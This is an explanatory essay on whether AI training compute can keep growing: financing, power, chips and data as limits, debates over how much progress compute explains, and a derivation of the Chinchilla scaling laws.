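Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing much faster than the cash from their operations. Epoch AI fitted trends to the companies' accounts from 2023 to early 2026 and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake operating cash in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

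Companies can spend more than they earn, at least for a while. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. AI developers can also borrow against future income. In November 2025 Anthropic, which then had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, announced a $50 billion build-out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. About $34.5 billion of the debt was for chips, and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

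Borrowing only postpones the problem, because someone eventually has to earn the money back. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Four more years of 70% annual growth would take it to about 8% of world output. The consensus analyst forecasts that Vanguard collected instead level off at $1.1 to 1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

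### Electricity and building time

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, has estimates of the largest training run that each of four physical constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
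| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

The overall conclusion was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electrical power would likely be the first limit.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but the researchers expected it to need only about 200 times as much power, around 6 gigawatts. They assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Without longer runs, it would need about 17 gigawatts. For comparison, the United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023.

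The researchers estimated that by 2030 power, including new plants, would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs. Getting the power in time is harder than paying for it. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but new projects wait about five years to connect to the US grid, and transmission lines take about ten. Developers can partly get around local shortages by splitting a training run between several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model.

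Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, extends the argument about time to the whole supply chain:

| A developer's investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to 30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
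| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, so they will probably invest in stages and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between stages. On this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, whereas a simple extrapolation gives 2030.

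So far there is little sign of this slowdown among the leading developers. The forecast started with the value of OpenAI's compute growing 2.2 times a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the growth in compute spending at 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies in a hurry can also shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

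### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. In 2024, the main limits on production were making this memory and packaging it together with the processor. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since those for the 2 million H100 chips expected that year would have used only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops for that capacity. Once they have taken over most of it, further growth will depend on new factories.

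Memory is now the more obvious shortage. Epoch AI found that it makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. It has just three global suppliers, and demand has given them unusual power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

### Human-written text

The web holds around 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, Epoch AI estimated, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what counts. How large a run this supports depends on how many tokens a model needs for each parameter. A common rule is 20, in which case 500 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

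6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 150 times the training compute of Grok 4, and developers would reach it in late 2028 if training compute grew fivefold each year.

Text may run short sooner than that. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which the sparsest of these models needed about six times as many tokens per active parameter as ordinary ones. If the same holds at a much larger scale, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only eight times Grok 4's, would need 400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed training sets in 2025 had around 40 trillion. Developers can reuse text, and one study found up to about five passes over the same data worked nearly as well as new data, but that would provide only half the tokens needed.

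Training compute could keep growing even if developers ran out of text. Images and video might triple the available data, though nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also train on text that other models generate.

### How earlier forecasts have done

People have predicted an end to this growth before. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that further progress would require a partial shift away from using more and more compute. Growth continued, and Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020.

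Epoch AI's projections have mostly held up so far. Up to Grok 4, training compute grew at least as fast as the 4 times a year that Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study. At that rate, the largest training run should now exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, but no run of that size has been publicly reported. Epoch AI also expected data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest is already approaching 1 gigawatt. Price-performance has grown 1.49 times a year, faster than the 1.35 used in the run-length calculation. The main exception is that training runs have not lengthened as projected.

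In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, or about 10²⁹ FLOP, and need about 10 gigawatts of power. It is too early to check this. Epoch AI has also given a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts, and the lower end matches plans companies have already announced.

### A growing share of the world's chips

The supply of new AI computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI found that this slowdown was not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. One sign of continued growth is that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled its quarterly shipments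 of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The compute used in training runs is growing 5 times a year, while the supply of chips is growing 2.5 times a year. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply because leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips and can put a larger share of their own chips into one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been in operation worldwide.

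| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | 38% |

The total is uncertain because nobody knows how long after sale chips are installed. If only 12 million chips were running, the five had about half of them. The rest of the world's AI chips are used for work such as recommending videos, running smaller companies' models and serving cloud customers.

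OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If two companies that together held 20% of the world's computing power quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would hold more than 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the total.

The world's supply of AI chips also limits how large a single training run can get. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it lasted. If runs grow 5 times a year and the installed total grows 2.5 times, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030. Developers would hit a limit well before then, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and they share the world's supply with competitors. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a single run could use at most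 16 to 40% of the world's AI chips. The middle of that range, 26%, is about three and a half doublings from 2.5%, so runs would reach it around early 2029.

To keep compute growing 4 times a year beyond that point, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, compute would still grow, but more slowly. Even with flat spending, companies would add new chips to the ones they already had, and each generation would be better than the last.

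### What another millionfold would cost

At 5 times a year, another millionfold increase in training compute would take about 8.6 years, so a run a million times as large as Grok 4's would arrive in early 2034. *Slowdown After 2028* provides a starting point for the cost. In 2024 a system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 to 5 billion and could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months, a bit less than Grok 4 needed. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49 times a year, a dollar will buy about 31 times as much computing after 8.6 years. A system a million times as powerful would then cost about 32,000 times as much:

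$4.5 billion × 32,000 ≈ $145 trillion

That is more than the world produces in a year. Extending the run to nine months would reduce the cost to about $56 trillion. The owner could also use the system for other things afterwards. If the system lasted four years and the run were charged only for the three and a half months it used, the cost would still be more than $10 trillion.

A thousandfold increase is closer to what companies could afford. *AI in 2030* puts the cost of a training system that year at about $200 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* puts it at $770 billion, but expresses doubt that anyone would pay that much unless AI had become far more capable by then.

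According to the post, once spending stops rising, the computing power of training systems will grow only as fast as price-performance, at about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth it projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050. One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because factories would keep producing more chips and chip designers would have to accept lower profits, and suggested 1.56 times a year, which would shorten the wait to 17 years. Price-performance has recently improved by 1.49 times a year, but even at that rate, another millionfold increase on a flat budget would take about 35 years.

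## What it would mean for computing power to explain progress

Training compute and the abilities of AI systems have both grown enormously since 1998, which doesn't yet tell us how far one depended on the other. Someone who believes that compute explains progress could be making any of three claims:

- Compute was *necessary*. Without its growth, the progress would not have happened.
- Compute was *sufficient*. The methods of 1998 would do as well as today's if they ran on today's computers.
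- Compute contributed a certain *share*, say 70%, and other causes contributed the rest.

If more compute and new methods were both necessary for recent progress, then neither was sufficient, and there may be no correct way to divide the progress between them. A new method that works well on an old computer is evidence that more compute wasn't necessary, while an old method that works well on a new computer is evidence that more compute was sufficient. To estimate compute's share, researchers need results for both old and new methods on both old and new computers.

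### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If a researcher's computer never improved, the only way to make progress would be to build in human knowledge of the task. Doing so usually helps for a while, but over slightly more than the length of a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

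Sutton gave four main examples:

| Field | Methods built on human knowledge | Methods that won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs that drew on how people understand the game | Very deep search through possible moves, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Knowledge of the game, used to avoid searching | Search, combined with learning from games the program played against itself, about 20 years later |
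| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s onwards, then deep neural networks |
| Vision | Hand-designed ways to find edges, simple shapes or other features | Convolutional neural networks |

He concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He therefore argued that researchers should stop building in what they know about objects or space, and write programs that can discover such things for themselves.

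Sutton's argument is mainly about which methods to work on, and it doesn't establish that compute was sufficient. No old program won in any of the four fields just by running on a faster machine. The 1997 chess program had special software as well as special hardware, and Go programs also had to learn how to judge a position. Sutton wrote that speech recognition improved once massive computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He also chose his examples, and did not count the general methods that used a lot of compute and failed. He has since criticised language models, so he does not think more compute makes every method worthwhile.

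As KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) pointed out, the essay has the unwelcome implication that insights from neuroscience, mathematics and psychology are useless for progress in AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had replied to the essay within a week of its publication, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that the winning methods had needed plenty of human insight. His first example was convolution, which builds into a network the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in an image. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. In his view, human ingenuity was still required but had moved to other tasks, such as choosing the network's design and training procedure and labelling the training images with what it should learn.

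The two positions are closer than they look. Sutton accepted that vision networks still have convolution built in, and Brooks did not deny that they need a lot of computation. Backpropagation and convolution are general methods, but people had to invent them. Sutton and Brooks disagree about how much such inventions matter compared with faster computers, and neither essay tried to measure this.

### Swapping old and new

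Modern chess programs can run on old computers, so we can test Sutton's first example. IBM used a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov. According to the forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the modern program Stockfish 8 would have an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of about 3,000 on an ordinary 1997 desktop computer, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware. It would drop to Kasparov's level only on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. Better software improved play as much as 100 to 1,000 times more compute would have.

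Beating Kasparov with the software of 1997 required a supercomputer. Better software could have done it on a cheap desktop in 1994, but nobody had written it. The comparison also leaves out the compute that programmers later used to find and test their improvements, which that desktop might not have been able to provide.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar comparison for neural networks. He rebuilt a digit-reading network that Yann LeCun's group had published in 1989, a predecessor of LeNet-5. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training had taken three days on a Sun workstation. It took about 90 seconds on the processor of Karpathy's laptop, which was about 3,000 times faster. He thought a graphics chip and some changes to the procedure would probably make it another 100 times faster.

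The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from the later collection that LeCun's group had used for LeNet-5. He then added modern techniques, keeping the size of the network the same:

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 network, as originally reported | 102 |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 82 |
| With a modern loss and a modern form of gradient descent | 72 |
| Also shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 43 |
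| Also using dropout and a simpler response curve for the neurons | 32 |
| Reconstruction with 50,000 training images and no modern techniques | 54 |
| Modern techniques and 50,000 training images | 24 |

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples.

The faster computer did not improve accuracy by itself, because it only performed the same steps in less time. Karpathy found that training the original version for longer didn't help much either. An old method can benefit from more compute only if someone uses that compute to train a larger network or to train on more data.

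Modern techniques alone removed about 60% of the errors, from 82 to 32. They made training almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so the lack of faster computers did not keep them from this improvement. But Karpathy then ran out of techniques that helped. A tiny version of the Transformer did worse than the convolutional network, and several other inventions of the past 33 years matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

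The gain from more data also depended on compute. Karpathy trained the network on 50,000 images, going through them 100 times, so it processed about 30 times as many images as in the original training. This training would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation.

### A record with an old method

The best evidence that compute was sufficient also comes from handwritten digits. By the late 2000s, most researchers were trying to improve digit recognition with increasingly complicated methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues instead trained much larger versions of plain networks without convolution, a kind known since the 1980s. They used ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, which was about 40 times as fast as a standard processor for this purpose.

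Their best network had 12.1 million weights and got 0.35% of the test digits wrong, beating the previous record of 0.39%. In 1998, the best plain network that LeCun and colleagues tested got 1.6% wrong, even after a program had removed the digits' slant. For this task, plain networks with many layers mostly needed more training. Researchers had come to believe that such networks were hard to train because the slopes that backpropagation computes tend to shrink towards zero in the early layers.

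These results can also be used to check Brooks's argument about the cost of doing without convolution. Networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1% error after 20 to 30 passes through the training images, which is close to LeNet-5's 0.95%. Taking 25 passes and the largest network gives

6 × 12.1 million weights × 60,000 images × 25 passes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That is about 40 times LeNet-5's training compute, so on small images of digits, convolution reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100. The reduction is probably larger for large photographs, where an object can appear in many more places. The record took much more compute. Cireşan and colleagues reported more than 10¹⁵ weight updates for each network, or at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken the processor that trained LeNet-5 about 16 years.

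But part of the method was more recent. Before each pass, a program stretched, rotated and warped all the training images, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. The warping, which imitates the uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand, dates from 2003. The researchers also rotated ones and sevens less than other digits because the two are easy to confuse. This added human knowledge of the task through the data, as Brooks had described. LeCun and colleagues had already trained plain networks on images with simpler distortions, which lowered the error rate of their largest network only from 2.95% to 2.45%. Most of the later improvement therefore probably came from larger networks and longer training, although nobody tested the changes separately.

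Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. They had a good case for handwritten digits. It is much less clear that the same approach would have worked for harder tasks, where nobody had enough labelled examples and a simple program couldn't make more by warping the existing ones.

### From LeNet-5 to AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Like LeNet-5, it is a convolutional network trained with backpropagation, but much else had changed:

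| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| **Computation** | | |
| Training compute | 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Hardware | One 200 MHz processor | Two graphics chips |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days |
| **Data** | | |
| Training images | 60,000 small grey digits | 1.2 million colour photographs |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Method** | | |
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
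| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Response of a neuron | A curve that flattens at both ends | Zero for negative sums, a straight line for positive ones |
| Protection against memorising | No special technique | Dropout |

AlexNet's training compute was almost 200,000 times as large as LeNet-5's. AlexNet needed about 2,200 times as much arithmetic for each image and processed 90 times as many images, counting repeats. Nearly all of the increase came from faster hardware, since training took only about twice as long. AlexNet would have taken about 1,300 years to train at LeNet-5's training speed.

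This is strong evidence that compute was necessary for AlexNet. The size of the increase surprised even people who expected compute to matter. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Google's Jeffrey Dean (2022) recalled that when he wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990, on training one network with many processors, he was convinced that 64 processors would allow neural networks to solve much more interesting problems. He later estimated that they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. He wrote that Moore's law made computers this powerful available from about 2008, but doubling every two years from 1990 to 2008 gives a factor of only about 500. Most of the millionfold increase presumably came from graphics chips and from using many machines together.

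The labelled photographs that LeCun had lacked in the 1990s were necessary too. Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's training images, by searching the web for pictures and paying people to check what they contained. Understanding AI reports that labelling with student helpers would have taken more than 18 years. Hiring people through an online marketplace for small tasks reduced that to two years.

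The data were not sufficient either. Teams had competed on ImageNet photographs in 2010 and 2011, and both winners used support vector machines, a popular learning method at the time, rather than neural networks. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet had the right category among its first five guesses for 85% of the test images, 10 percentage points more than the 2011 winner.

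The comparison can't show how well the methods of 1998 would have done with AlexNet's chips and photographs, because computation, data and method all changed. Dropout and the new response curve probably helped. Adding them to Karpathy's small network and training it somewhat longer reduced its errors from 43 to 32. But that network was thousands of times smaller than AlexNet, and the techniques' effect may depend on the network's size.

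### Why there may be no correct share

Suppose that researchers did test every combination. They might still be unable to say what share of the progress came from compute. Take an invented example, in which a higher score is better:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 10 |
| New method | 2 | 100 |

Progress from the old method with little compute to the new method with much compute is a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. If compute is added first, the score rises from 1 to 10. That is one of the two orders of magnitude, so compute gets half the credit. If the new method is added first, the score rises from 1 to 2, and compute then takes it from 2 to 100:

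log(100 / 2) / log(100 / 1) = 1.70 / 2 = 85%

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new method doubles the score with little compute but multiplies it by 10 with a lot. Compute alone multiplies the score by 10 and the new method alone by 2, but together they multiply it by 100, which is 5 times the product of their separate effects. Each calculation attributes that extra factor of 5 to whichever change it adds last.

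Real software can behave in the same way. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new programs on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. The programs solve logic puzzles in which they must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. There were 200 puzzles with a limit of 15 minutes each. Averaged over three old and three new programs, the numbers solved were:

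| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new programs on the old computer solved more puzzles than the old programs on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. But the size of hardware's contribution depends on which programs are used to measure it. The faster computer let the old programs solve 27 more puzzles and the new programs 97 more. Hardware therefore accounts for 20% of the total gain of 138 if it is added before the new programs, and 70% if it is added after them. Two decades of better hardware raised the score of one old program, Grasp, only from 73 solved puzzles to 76.

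Two causes can also overlap, so that each contributes less when the other is present. In Karpathy's experiment, more data removed 28 errors from the reconstructed 1989 network but only 8 from the version with modern techniques. The data and the techniques both helped partly by reducing how much the network memorised its few examples. Together they removed 58 errors, so data accounts for 48% of the improvement if it is added first and 14% if it is added last.

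A common solution is to calculate each cause's share for every possible order and take the average, which economists call the Shapley value. In the invented example, compute gets (50% + 85%) / 2 = 67.5% and the new method gets 32.5%. Averaging is a reasonable rule for dividing credit because the shares always add up to 100% and no cause gains from its place in the order.

Averaging doesn't show what would have happened without one of the causes. In the table, the new method without more compute raises the score to 2, not to the 4.5 or so that one might infer from its 32.5% share of the two orders of magnitude. Averaging divides the joint factor of 5 equally between compute and the method, and no experiment can show that an equal division is right.

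Compute's share also depends on how many causes there are. If the new method consisted of two separate ideas, and the factor of 5 appeared only when both were combined with more compute, averaging would give compute a third of that factor and lower its share to about 62%. The scale matters too. If progress in the invented example is measured in points rather than orders of magnitude, compute accounts for 9% of it when added first and 99% when added last.

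Researchers often find new methods by running many experiments, which takes compute. If faster computers made it possible to discover the new method, some of the credit for that method belongs to compute, but we can't tell how much from the four numbers in the table.

Compute's share of the credit doesn't always depend on whether compute or the new method came first. If the new method in the example had scored 2 with little compute and 20 with a lot, it would have doubled the score in both cases, and compute's share would have been 77% in either order. So a single share makes sense for language models only if better algorithms give about the same advantage at every scale. Researchers have tested whether they do by training the Transformer and an older design, the LSTM, with different amounts of compute.

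## What more compute does when the method stays the same

To measure the effect of more compute on a single method, researchers train many models with the same design and the same kind of text, changing only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They then fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, that predicts each model's loss from these two numbers. Because the method stays the same, the improvement from small runs to large ones has to come from scale. This makes scaling laws the clearest evidence that compute drives progress. However, larger runs usually need more text as well, so the improvement is rarely due to computation alone.

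### From power laws to Chinchilla

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), an early study from the Chinese company Baidu, tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell along a *power law* as the researchers scaled up. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If ten times as much data cuts the error by a quarter, the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by a quarter. A power law appears as a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

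*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reports similar experiments with the Transformer. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the loss followed power laws in parameters, tokens and compute over many orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. With the best split of compute between parameters and tokens that Kaplan and colleagues could find, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

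"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make their model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Models soon became much larger, but most were still trained on around 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the large language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, with the same amount of compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.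 It did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60.0%.

### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Loss at the end of training, averaged over tokens | – |
| *N* | Number of parameters | – |
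| *D* | Number of training tokens | – |
| *E* | Loss that even a perfect model would have | 1.69 |
| *A* and α | Size of the loss due to limited parameters, and how fast it shrinks as *N* grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| *B* and β | Size of the loss due to limited training, and how fast it shrinks as *D* grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

*E* is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word comes after "She opened the". A loss of 1.69 means that even a perfect model would typically give the correct token a probability of e^−1.69, or 18%. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*, the part that more compute can remove. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the first of these terms by 10^0.34, or 2.2, but leaves the second unchanged. Increasing only the size of the model or only the amount of text therefore helps less and less.

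The values of α and β come from experiments, and for years no theory could predict such numbers for real text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) made such a prediction for the case where the amount of data limits performance. It used two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as more of the preceding text is known. The predictions closely matched results from small models trained on two collections of text. The slope of a scaling law may therefore depend as much on the properties of language as on the design of the network.

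### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

Training compute *C* is about 6*ND*, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens. Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* gives

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B* × (6*N*/*C*)^β

As *N* grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to *N*, setting the result to zero and multiplying by *N* gives

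α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Combining the equation with *C* = 6*ND* gives the best model size and number of tokens for any amount of compute:

*N* = *G* × (*C*/6)^(β/(α+β))

*D* = (1/*G*) × (*C*/6)^(α/(α+β))

where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponents are 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated them in two ways that don't use the formula, by finding the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute, and got 0.49 to 0.50 for parameters. If both exponents are 0.5, ten times as much compute should go into a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as many tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays at about 20 at every scale, compared with only one for Gopher.

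### Why Kaplan's recipe was different

Kaplan and colleagues' recipe had an exponent of 0.73 for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning rate explained this. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, but Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

That turned out to be a minor cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed out that Kaplan's team had not counted the parameters in the lookup tables for tokens. These tables can hold most of a small model's parameters, but they grow more slowly than the rest of the network, so leaving them out makes models seem to grow faster than they do and the exponent look too high. Pearce and Song took the formula fitted to Hoffmann's data, counted parameters Kaplan's way over Kaplan's range of model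 sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step. Their exponent for parameters fell from a value close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens processed at each training step:

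| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after the warm-up, but with the rate and batch size chosen for each model size | 0.50 |

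Kaplan's warm-up was so long that the smallest models had barely finished it when they reached their optimal number of training tokens. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the warm-up, learning rate and batch size lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only slightly in large ones. So researchers who use the same settings for every run can overestimate the benefit of compute, because part of the apparent gain from scale comes from the small models' bad settings.

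### How much loss more compute removes

When developers divide compute in the best way, both parts of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate, in proportion to *C* raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With Hoffmann and colleagues' values:

0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Halving the part of the reducible loss due to limited parameters takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the part due to limited training takes 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes 7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91 times as much compute. A millionfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by 10^(6 × 0.154), or a little over 8.

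These numbers have since changed, because Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake in fitting the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the published values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, when the same paper's other two methods gave about 20. They recovered the data for 240 models from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and compute is more effective with them:

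| Fit | Quantity that shrinks | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve it | Effect of a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times | Divides it by 2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.154 | 91 times | Divides it by 8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss | 0.178 | 49 times | Divides it by 12 |

Kaplan's result looks much worse mainly because that formula has no *E*. It treats the whole loss as removable with more compute, including the part caused by the unpredictability of text. Pearce and Song showed that this omission, together with the small models and the missing parameters, roughly explains the low exponent.

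The corrected formula also gives the loss for any amount of compute. The middle row is close to Chinchilla:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.84 | 3.66 | 2.6% |
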